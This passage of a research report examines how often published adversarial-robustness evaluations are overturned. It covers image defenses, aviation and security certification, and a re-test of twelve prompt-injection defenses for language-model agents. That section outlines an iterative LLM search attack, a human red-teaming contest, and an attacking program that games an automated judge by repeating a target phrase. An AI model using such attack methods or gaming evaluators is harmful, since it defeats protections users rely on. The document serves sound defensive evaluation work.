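An attacker can in principle compute a gradient through all of DiffPure's steps, but storing the intermediate results takes an impractical amount of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving an equation backward in time. Under AutoAttack with this gradient, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% at a perturbation budget of 8 levels. This was a serious adaptive evaluation by the standards of the time, since the attacker knew the defense and used a gradient through all of it.

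Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint method depends on the accuracy of the numerical equation solver. They replaced the cleaning process with one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so they could compute the gradient directly. PGD with averaging over the noise then reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method.

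They found a more striking example in SODEF, a defense without a diffusion model. SODEF appeared to raise a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack's gradients were computed with the adjoint method. With the full gradient, accuracy was 49.28%, lower than with no defense.

The older method of treating the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged was even weaker, leaving DiffPure at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this method works on simple filters because they barely change an image, while diffusion models noticeably change even ordinary images. In this case, the checklist's advice to approximate such steps misled evaluators.

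Others kept re-evaluating DiffPure. *DiffAttack* (2023) added loss terms at intermediate steps of the cleaning. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed the exact gradient and averaged it over the noise. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival defense, tested DiffPure with its own attack. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu then found errors in every earlier program for computing the exact gradient in *DiffBreak* (2024), including small rounding differences between the forward and backward passes and too few noise samples.

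| Evaluation | Attack and rule for counting | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack with the adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD through a shortened process | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | Extra loss terms during cleaning | 46.88% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Exact gradient, averaged over noise | 55.96% |
| *ADBM* | Its own adaptive attack | 45.83% |
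| DiffHammer, 2024, as Kassis and colleagues report it | Attack succeeds if any of 10 cleanings fails | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradient, one cleaning | 48.05% |
| | Corrected gradient, any of 20 cleanings fails | 30.86% |
| | Corrected gradient, any of 10 cleanings fails | 17.19% |
| | Corrected gradient, majority vote of 10 cleanings | 39.45% |

The figures don't fall steadily, because the studies used different classifiers, numbers of attack steps and rules for counting. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, so chance could move a figure near 40% by about 6 points either way.

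The rule for counting successful attacks matters most. DiffPure cleans an image once, with fresh noise, so the same image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. If an image fools the classifier in 15% of cleanings, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 80% chance of success. The 17.19% figure is appropriate when attackers can retry, and the 48.05% figure when they get only one attempt. Majority voting is a different, stronger defense that Kassis and colleagues proposed. They also reduced accuracy under majority voting to about 3% with a different kind of attack, which measures changes to an image by how visible they are to people. That attack falls outside DiffPure's original threat model, so the result does not refute DiffPure's claim.

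The same team traced an even higher claim to a simple programming error. MimicDiffusion builds a new image from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as a guide. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy, over 20 points above DiffPure's claim. The attack's gradient depended on second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default, so the attack had no useful direction to follow. When the team restored these derivatives, accuracy under majority voting fell to 25.78%.

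A strict auditor would probably have passed DiffPure's paper on the adaptive-attack item. Reading the code might not have helped either, because the adjoint method is a legitimate technique and finding the problem required comparing its gradients with more accurate ones. MimicDiffusion's figure was implausible enough to make a reader of the paper suspicious, but the cause was visible only in the code.

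### Why a longer list would not have closed the gap

The 2019 list records past mistakes, so it couldn't include the adjoint method, which no one was yet using to attack diffusion models. Later guidance warned against it. Lee and Kim recommended PGD over AutoAttack for these defenses, with direct gradients where memory allows and a shortened process where it doesn't. Other researchers have adopted this approach, including in *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion defense and warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness. But by the time *NADD* appeared, Kassis and colleagues had found new errors in the programs that compute direct gradients.

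Tramèr and colleagues' informal "no-free-lunch theorem" holds that, for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. For example, a rounding step that blocks the gradient can stop a gradient-based attack. This doesn't prove that real defenses exploit gaps in the list. Few developers set out to exploit those gaps, but they can do so by accident.

Measured robust accuracy is true robust accuracy plus the share of images where the attack missed an adversarial example. Suppose a developer tries two designs, each with a true robust accuracy of 10%. The attack misses adversarial examples for 20 of every 100 images on one design and 50 on the other, so the designs score 30% and 60%. The developer continues with the one that scored 60%. Repeatedly testing a defense against the same attacks while improving it therefore tends to select designs on which those attacks work badly.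 A public checklist with standard attacks makes this more likely, because everyone tunes against the same tests.

Good attacks don't always follow the advice for designing them, and Tramèr and colleagues stress that their own themes are not hard-and-fast rules. They attacked EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of three networks, with a loss that violated their advice on consistency. They tried this loss first because it was simple, and it reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

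Developers also have little reason to break their own defense, because a team that succeeds loses its main result and must start again. None of these studies measured motives, so this explanation rests mostly on plausibility. The large amount of computation needed to attack some defenses, however, is well documented. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on one diffusion defense processed 16 images a day on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, testing a thousand images on one processor would take about two months.

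Developers also want results that reviewers can compare with earlier ones. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites studies showing that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses, but still uses AutoAttack with full gradients so that its results are comparable with those for adversarial training. That is a legitimate reason, but finding out how robust the defense is requires the strongest attack, even if nobody else used it.

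The incentives reverse once somebody publishes a break, because defenders then have a reason to look for errors in the attack. People seem to be much better at finding mistakes in evaluations whose results they dislike. Fort looked for an error in the attack on his defense and found one. Of the thirteen teams that Tramèr and colleagues contacted, twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

### How much the existing list would have caught

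Defenders of the checklist can reply, and are largely right, that it already covered most of these flaws. A strict auditor could have rejected four of the ten evaluations described here from the paper alone: Ensemble Diversity, the error-correcting codes, k-winners-take-all and Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The papers on Mixup Inference, Hu and colleagues' detector and MimicDiffusion contained warning signs, and checking the code would have confirmed the flaws. For The Odds are Odd, Yin and colleagues' detectors, and DiffPure, the auditor would probably have had to invent a better attack or run a new kind of comparison.

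Tramèr and colleagues also blamed the evaluators' methods. Four years later, Zhang and colleagues agreed, saying that breaking a defense is mainly a matter of applying known techniques rigorously. If reviewers had enforced the checklist, they would have stopped many bad evaluations.

The reply that these evaluations did not comply with the checklist is weaker when it relies on the adaptive-attack item. Every failed evaluation here violated that item in the sense that a better attack existed. But an auditor can know this only after somebody has found the better attack, and by then the checklist is no longer needed. Before that, the auditor can check only whether the attack seems to fit the defense, and the evaluation in The Odds are Odd would have passed that check.

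These cases also don't show how well the list works when people follow it. Ensemble Diversity and The Odds are Odd appeared at a conference in 2019, so their developers may have finished their experiments before the list came out. These defenses aren't a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about evaluations in general.

Running the checks also helps only if someone acts on the results. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion defenses that clean up web pages before an AI agent acts on them. Its attack uses knowledge of the defense, computes exact gradients and averages over the noise, and the paper reports both a convergence check and a large-budget check. Continuing the attack for longer lowered one defense's accuracy by another 15 points, though with only 20 pages the true drop could be about 3 to 30 points. At a budget of 128 levels, which is enough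 to turn any image grey, two defenses still had 30% and 35% accuracy on 10 pages. Both checks would satisfy the checklist, but their results suggest that the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

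## How often were such evaluations later overturned?

In studies where experts re-attacked a whole group of published defenses, they almost always overturned the original evaluations. Athalye and colleagues overturned seven of nine in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues overturned thirteen of thirteen in 2020. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overturned twelve of twelve for language model defenses. Croce and Hein measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 57 of 58 image models, even without tailoring their attacks to individual defenses. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested defenses that run an optimization on each input and found none significantly better than a fixed model.

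Most of the evaluations behind these totals did not comply with a checklist, so a developer who cites compliance needs the overturn rate for those that did.

| Study | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | All white-box defenses without proofs at one conference | 7 of 9 fell, 6 of them completely |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | One defense per idea, from three leading conferences | 13 of 13 fell, 10 of them completely or nearly so |
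| Croce and Hein, 2020 | Recent conference papers with a model or code available | 57 of 58 models scored lower, 20 of them by more than 10 points |
| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | A representative variety of test-time defenses | None significantly better than a fixed model |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Recent language-model defenses of different types | 12 of 12 fell, most to attack success rates above 90% |

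### Every white-box defense at one conference

The 2018 sample is the least selective. Athalye and colleagues took the papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker. They left out two papers that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the network. The nine papers they kept include one on a detection method that its developers said they hadn't intended as a defense.

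The drops in accuracy were large. Thermometer encoding rewrites each color value as a row of zeros and ones. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues measured 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero for a defense that randomly resizes and pads each picture. Only one attack fell short of full success, working 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator.

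These evaluations predate the 2019 checklist, and most of the developers had not done what it later asked. One team tested a randomized defense with a single gradient step. The team behind the resizing defense dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". The developers of thermometer encoding did design a white-box attack for their encoded images, but it left accuracy at 80%. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, which was a warning that the white-box attack was weak.

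### Thirteen evaluations against four checklist items

Adaptive attacks had become standard by 2020, so the thirteen re-evaluations of that year should come closer to testing compliance. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and clearly illustrated some idea, taking only one defense per idea. They published results for every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break.

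The table shows what they wrote about four checklist items in each original evaluation. "Not stated" means they did not mention the item, so the original paper may still include the check.

| Defense | Reported → re-measured accuracy | Adaptive attack | Adequate convergence | Sane accuracy curve | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50% → 0.16% | Not stated | No, 20–40 steps | No curve | No, only transfer attacks |
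| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected → 0% | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Generative classifiers | Not stated → 0% | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed → half of images fooled with about 15 | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | 24% → under 0.5% | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
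| Error-correcting codes | 57% → under 5% | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% → 0% | Not stated | No, 10 steps | Odd values | No, by implication |
| EMPIR | 13.5% → 1.5%, at a smaller budget | No explicit one | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Temporal Dependency (speech) | Not stated → every attack succeeds | Yes | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Mixup Inference | 57% → 43.9% | Yes, but flawed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
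| ME-Net, without and with adversarial training | 35% → 15%; 50% → 32% | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues' detectors, two versions | 30% → 11%; 55% → 37% | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | Not stated → 0% | Yes, but flawed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

No evaluation has a clear "yes" in all four columns. Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all thirteen evaluations involved adaptive attacks, but their case descriptions confirm this for only six. Three had none, although the code for one of these, EMPIR, included an approximate gradient for layers that lack a usable one. The descriptions leave it unclear whether the other four involved adaptive attacks.

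Of the table's 52 entries on checklist items, 33 are "not stated", because Tramèr and colleagues wrote to teach people how to design attacks, not to audit compliance. They were also more likely to mention a check that had gone wrong than one that had gone right, since the mistake helped them find an attack.

Four of the six evaluations with a confirmed adaptive attack had another flaw that the checklist covers. The attack on Temporal Dependency failed on some inputs even with no limit on the size of the change. Mixup Inference averaged finished attacks instead of gradients, and ME-Net restarted its attack several times but did not average over the defense's randomness at each step. Hu and colleagues used a faulty version of PGD. In the other two evaluations, those of The Odds are Odd and the detectors of Yin and colleagues, the flaw was in the attack's objective. These are the only two of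 the thirteen that a strict auditor might have passed. Later attacks broke the first defense completely and the second partly.

Mixup Inference's accuracy under attack fell by only about 13 points, but that was almost all of its claimed benefit. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. ME-Net's own training does seem to have made the network a little more robust, since Tramèr and colleagues could not get the accuracy of the classifier inside it below 10%. Some of these defenses had real but small effects that their developers overstated.

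### One fixed attack on 58 models

Croce and Hein used a larger sample and a weaker attack. They gathered models from 35 papers at recent conferences, using the developers' own trained models where they could get them and otherwise retraining them from released code. Several developers did not reply or could not even supply the code, so the sample leaves out evaluations that nobody can check.

How many of these evaluations count as overturned depends heavily on the cutoff used. The following counts are for the 49 models without random components.

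| Fall in accuracy under AutoAttack | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall | 48 | 98% |
| More than 10 points | 13 | 27% |
| More than 30 points | 8 | 16% |

The main results cover 46 of these models, with a median fall of about 4 points. AutoAttack therefore tightened the bound only slightly for a typical paper, but a minority of evaluations had much larger falls. The worst was for a handwritten-digit defense, which went from a reported 64% to zero.

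Randomized defenses did much worse. Seven of the nine randomized models lost more than 10 points, and three lost more than 25. But six of the nine results come from a single paper, so they are not nine independent tests.

A fixed attack underestimates how many evaluations a determined expert would overturn. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and that it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. The 27% in the table is best read as a lower bound for this sample. It also combines compliant and non-compliant evaluations, and Croce and Hein don't say how many papers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines.

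The 2022 study by Croce and colleagues covers test-time defenses, which were new when the checklist appeared. These defenses optimize something for each input, such as the input itself, before giving an answer. Croce and colleagues found that some of them made the underlying fixed model less robust and slower to run. They extended the 2019 checklist with concrete steps for such defenses, which suggests that they thought the original gave too little help. They mainly compared the defenses with the fixed model, not with each paper's claim, so their results don't convert directly into a rate of overturned evaluations.

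The public leaderboard RobustBench is the closest thing to a running record of overturned evaluations. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models and listed two figures for each, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The gap between them shows how far later attacks have lowered the AutoAttack estimate. A small gap may mean that the estimate was accurate or that nobody has attacked the model again.

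### Twelve defenses for language models

The results for language models are the most lopsided. Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) picked twelve recent defenses to cover four approaches: adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs or outputs, and hiding a secret that an attacker would disturb. They chose the attack most likely to work on each defense and checked every success by hand. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

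| Defense | Original test, as the re-evaluators describe it | Attack success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Not stated | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Not stated | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers; StruQ | Not stated | 100% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Fixed benchmark attacks, 2% success | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Fixed prompts from earlier work | 94% |
| Protect AI; Model Armor | Not stated | About 90% for both |
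| PIGuard | Not stated | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Simple adaptive attacks and one generic automated attack, almost none missed | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Fixed prompts from earlier work | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

Only one of the twelve descriptions mentions an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues say that developers of these defenses usually reuse old attack prompts or run a generic automated attack with little compute, which they consider worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. The study is therefore good evidence against such evaluations, but it contains almost nothing about evaluations that comply with the checklists.

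Their search attack prompts a language model to write a malicious text, shows it the defended system's response, and has it try again, up to 800 times. In successful searches, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defense.

The near-zero figures depended partly on the test conditions. Against Spotlighting, which marks off the text the model should trust, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time on one model and 28% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search attack succeeded 99% of the time on both.

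Some defenses were only partly broken. The search attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios without a defense and in 47% with Spotlighting. This looks like an exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-based defenses add no robustness. With 80 scenarios, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap, though results also varied a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

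Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The participants did not know whether a defense was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search, the search succeeded on 69% and the participants together succeeded on all of them. The best participant succeeded on 75%, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than the search. So the participants' perfect combined score came from many people trying, and a popular product would also face many attackers.

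They draw four lessons. Small fixed tests are misleading. Automated attacks are useful, but a defense that survives them isn't necessarily robust. Human attackers are still needed, and should receive full details of the defense. Automated judges are unreliable, because an attacking program learns to raise the judge's score. In one of their runs, the program earned a high score by repeating a target phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defense.

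### What thirteen out of thirteen would prove

Suppose that experts could overturn a share *r* of all published evaluations. If Tramèr and colleagues had drawn theirs at random, all thirteen would fall with probability *r*¹³. The smallest *r* that gives this outcome at least a 5% chance is

$$r = 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.79$$

If the sample were random, we could therefore be 95% confident that at least 79% of evaluations would be overturned. The same calculation gives at least 78% for twelve out of twelve. For Athalye and colleagues' seven out of nine, the formula has to account for the two evaluations that were not overturned, and it gives at least 45%.

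The thirteen evaluations were not a random sample, so overturning all of them is quite compatible with an overall rate of 50%. Suppose that only half of all published evaluations would be overturned, but that an experienced reader is nine times as likely to pick a weak one as a sound one. Each pick then has a 0.9 probability of being overturned, and all thirteen would be overturned about a quarter of the time. With random picks, that would happen once in 8,192 attempts.

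The re-evaluators chose some defenses that they expected to fail. Tramèr and colleagues picked The Odds are Odd because it relied on what they call a common misconception, and k-winners-take-all because its success would have contradicted accepted wisdom about masked gradients. But they picked ME-Net because its developers had tested it thoroughly, and they expected Yin and colleagues' detectors to survive. The nine-to-one preference is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate.

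The rule of one defense per idea probably matters more. Croce and Hein found that the most robust models were variations on adversarial training, and most of those lost only a few points. A sample with one defense per idea gives this large family very little weight. Nasr and colleagues' sample had a similar effect because it left out defenses that make the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text. They excluded these because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. There were reasons to do so, since such defenses work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful, but with them included the score would not have been perfect.

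Evaluations that nobody re-tested could make the true rate higher or lower. Developers who release no code are hard to check, and their evaluations may be worse than average. But an expert who spends a month failing to break a defense has little to publish, so failed attacks are probably underreported. The totals also can't be added together, since some defenses appear in more than one study. Carlini co-wrote three of the five studies, and Croce and Hein co-wrote the other two, so the rates describe what a few of the best attackers in the field can do.

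### Evaluations that held up

Athalye and colleagues could not substantially lower the accuracy claimed in two of the nine papers they examined. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Na and colleagues had reported 16% for a variant of that method at about half the perturbation budget, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Na and colleagues' defense was weak, since ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same budget, but they had attacked it properly and reported what they found.

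Mądry and colleagues' evaluation is the best example of a thorough process whose result held up. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, such as one-step attacks beating many-step ones, and note that this evaluation had tested for all of them. Other researchers later treated the five signs as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that passing all five isn't conclusive because the signs don't cover every case of masking, particularly in defenses that inject random noise.

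AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of even Mądry and colleagues' model, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Few researchers would call the original evaluation overturned, but a developer who had promised at least 45%, as in the example from the start of this report, would have broken the promise. An assurance argument needs a margin for falls of this size. For evaluations that look sound, the median fall of about 4 points in Croce and Hein's main results is a reasonable starting point.

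AutoAttack did not lower the accuracy that Qin and colleagues had reported for their model, measuring 52.84% against their 52.81%. Their own attack had used 200 steps and 180 restarts, far more computation than AutoAttack needs. For a handwritten-digit model by Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy from 96.38% to 93.96%. A proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so later attacks can lower it by at most about 0.6 points more.

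### The rate for compliant evaluations

No study has sampled substantively compliant evaluations, so the rate at which they are overturned is unknown. The five studies indicate that evaluations relying on fixed or generic attacks are usually overturned when a skilled team attacks the defense, often with measured robustness dropping to nearly zero. Evaluations with an adaptive attack can also be overturned, including at least one whose paper showed no obvious warning signs.

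Only three cases provide evidence on compliance itself. The Odds are Odd and Yin and colleagues' detectors have no recorded lapse apart from a badly chosen objective, and both evaluations were overturned. Mądry and colleagues' evaluation passed every test for masked gradients, and later attacks lowered its reported accuracy by 3 points. Even if these cases were a random sample and an auditor had confirmed that all three complied, two overturned out of three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true rate. DiffPure is a possible fourth case, but it is discussed here because its evaluation was overturned, so including it would bias the count.

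To measure how often compliant evaluations are overturned, a study would need to draw published evaluations at random, have auditors judge their compliance before anyone attacked the defenses, and report the defenses that held as well as those that failed. If the true rate is near one half, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about a hundred compliant evaluations. Each would need its own tailored attack. For comparison, a team of four experts published thirteen such attacks in 2020.

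## Does following a prescribed process predict good outcomes in safety and security engineering?

Nobody has measured how often checklist-compliant robustness evaluations fail, but engineers in aviation, industrial control and IT security have relied on process evidence for decades and argued about it for nearly as long. IT security now has enough certified products to check part of that argument against data.

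### More prescribed work for more dangerous software

Aircraft makers usually satisfy regulators about their software by following DO-178C, a standard that sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (possible loss of the aircraft). It sets 26 objectives for level D, 62 for C, 69 for B and 71 for A. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must check more of them. Most objectives concern activities, such as reviewing the requirements.

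The testing rules show how the levels differ. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". At level B, the tests must make each decision in the code come out both ways. A test with both conditions true and another with both false would do that, and the faulty program would pass both. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This requires a test in which only one condition is true, which the faulty program would fail.

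IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four integrity levels, each with a target failure rate. A system in continuous use at the highest level must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate hardware's failure rate from the failure rates of its components. For software, the standard instead lists development techniques, which it generally recommends more strongly at higher levels.

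The weak point is the step from the techniques to the failure rate. Rushby (2006), of SRI International, noted in slides on certification that the standards-based approach leaves this step implicit. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that such standards work overall. They point out that no DO-178C objective directly measures how the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct. They argue that relying on an untested standard is an experiment in which developers build the software and only later find out whether it is safe. The experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the data needed to learn from it.

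DO-178C also leaves the safety analysis of the whole aircraft to other standards and takes the resulting requirements as given. Software can fully meet a bad requirement, just as a developer can rigorously test a defense against the wrong threat model.

### The case for a disciplined process

Defenders of these standards start from the limits of testing. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe it as widely accepted that statistical tests and operating experience can demonstrate only so much about software. The arithmetic is simple. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours is

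$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below λ, testers need about 3/λ hours without a failure, because a system that fails at rate λ has only a 5% chance of running that long without failing. For one failure per 100 million hours, that is 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. A hundred identical test rigs would still take more than three centuries.

Rare faults also make up a large share of the total. Ladkin (2005) cites Edward Adams's analysis of design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to find these faults.

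Since testing can't find such faults, defenders say, developers should at least rule out known mistakes. For example, if a team doesn't keep track of versions, nobody can be sure that it tested the version that flies. SABRE's four releases caused the same problem. Rushby credits standards with turning lessons learned into routine practice. Each requirement may catch faults that the others miss. A standard may also teach good habits, keep incompetent firms out of the market and give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design.

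This case is reasonable, and it doesn't assume that compliance guarantees safety. Defenders also cite the excellent record of aviation software, but that argument is less convincing. Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, that a standard may work less well for newer and more complex systems, and that a third factor, such as careful developers, may explain both. Several people at their 2014 workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard.

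If those people are right, compliance could still be useful as evidence, because an assurance argument needs process evidence that predicts a good result, whether or not the process causes it. But once customers start to demand compliance, careless teams will comply too, and compliance will predict good results less well.

### The case for looking at the product

Critics of relying on process evidence want evidence about the product itself. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford contrast software with a baby walker, which certifiers put through precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. They argue that software needs this kind of certification, with tests specific to each domain or even each product.

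*5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides on assurance cases, classes statements such as "S was built using IEC61508" as arguments by "delegation", which have minimal credibility and are acceptable for consumers but not for producers. A buyer may have nothing better to rely on than the standard's reputation, whereas the producer can examine the system.

Practice has moved partway towards the critics' position. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, on off-the-shelf digital devices in nuclear plants, reports a trend over 20 years away from treating compliance with accepted practice as proof of adequate safety. Assessors increasingly expect explicit safety claims supported by arguments and evidence. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, notes that there is no consensus on the standards, and thinks it sensible to combine them with an assurance case because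 a case written without them ignores the field's accumulated experience.

In a robustness evaluation, measured accuracy under attack is product evidence of the kind that Wassyng and colleagues want, but it needs process evidence to support it.

### What Common Criteria levels predict

Common Criteria is the main international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, from firewalls to smartcards. The vendor writes a document stating what the product protects against and where its boundary lies. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. Many certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, with more thorough scrutiny at higher levels. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) concludes that if two products have the same security features, the one with the higher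 level is more secure.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, looked for known vulnerabilities in products certified under Common Criteria. They collected records of 5,356 certificates from the scheme's official portal and wrote a program that matched product names and versions to the US National Vulnerability Database. In a hand-checked sample of 100 certificates, 89% of the matches were correct. The program linked 362 certified products to 3,114 vulnerabilities, 59% of which became public only after certification.

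They then compared the number and average severity of vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid with the assurance level and the individual requirements behind it. They left out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to that database. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means that stricter scrutiny always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 means no relation.

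| Strictness of | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Configuration management capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |

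Janovsky and colleagues conclude that more rigorous requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The data reasonably support the claim about severity. The claim about the number of vulnerabilities rests on correlations no stronger than −0.08, which can be statistically significant in a sample of thousands and still be useless for prediction. Even for severity, where the correlation is −0.28, the assurance level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. That result also comes from far fewer products, about 180 judging by the reported p-values, because a product with no known vulnerability has no average severity.

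Strict evaluation could still be worthwhile despite these figures. The database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, so the counts depend on how many people looked as well as on how many flaws there were. If products with higher levels attract better attackers, a real benefit might not appear in the correlation. The study also has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show what certification itself achieves.

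Vendors also influence the result by setting the scope of the evaluation. In one case from the study, the evaluation of a network camera assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface. An evaluation can follow every step and still have little bearing on the attacks that customers face.

The most troubling case is a smartcard flaw called ROCA, which researchers disclosed in 2017. Infineon's chips generated encryption keys in a way that could let an attacker work out a secret key from the public one. The flaw affected Estonia's national identity cards, among others. Janovsky and colleagues linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those. Some of the chips had certificates at high assurance levels, where the evaluation is supposed to cover highly capable attackers.

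### The step that nobody can prescribe

Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at an accredited US laboratory, offers an explanation in *SoK*. The Common Criteria methodology divides most of an evaluator's job into "work units", which can specify every action for functional tests. For vulnerability analysis, they can specify only a general procedure of searching for known flaws, forming hypotheses and testing them. Patel writes, "There is no work unit for finding an unknown flaw."

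Evaluators who test a product against the standard profile for its category assume an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. The depth of their analysis depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time, and the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Researchers defeated one certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. Nobody had thought of this attack during the evaluation because it was so cheap.

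The adaptive attack holds the same position in the 2019 robustness checklist.

Patel also notes that recorded network traffic shows when a device correctly accepts a login. But if the device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only that the connection closed, and a crash might look the same. The evaluator needs other evidence that the device refused for the right reason. Similarly, a failed attack on a classifier does not show why the attack failed.

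Patel describes work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and makes no claims about how often each problem occurs. Patel had the least hands-on experience with vulnerability analysis and relied mostly on public records for that part.

### The missing study of safety software

There seems to be no study on the scale of *sec-certs* for DO-178C or IEC 61508. Graydon and Holloway explain that one would be difficult because serious accidents are too rare for meaningful statistics, companies keep their defect records private, and assessors interpret the same requirement differently.

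They list several more modest studies. John McDermid, a software-safety researcher, proposed checking whether standards work better at higher integrity levels, which is roughly what Janovsky and colleagues did for security. Other studies could survey assessors to find out whether they read a requirement the same way, which would address the gap between nominal and substantive compliance. Another option is to plant defects in a program and count how many its reviewers find, which follows the same idea as the binarization test for robustness evaluations.

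Each of these could show that a standard doesn't work, but not that it does. For example, reviewers who find every planted defect may still miss the kind that causes accidents.

### Probative blindness

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for cases where activities raise people's confidence in safety out of proportion to what they reveal about real problems. They found examples in official reports on four failures: the Boeing 787 battery fires, the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and an Australian home-insulation program in which four installers died.

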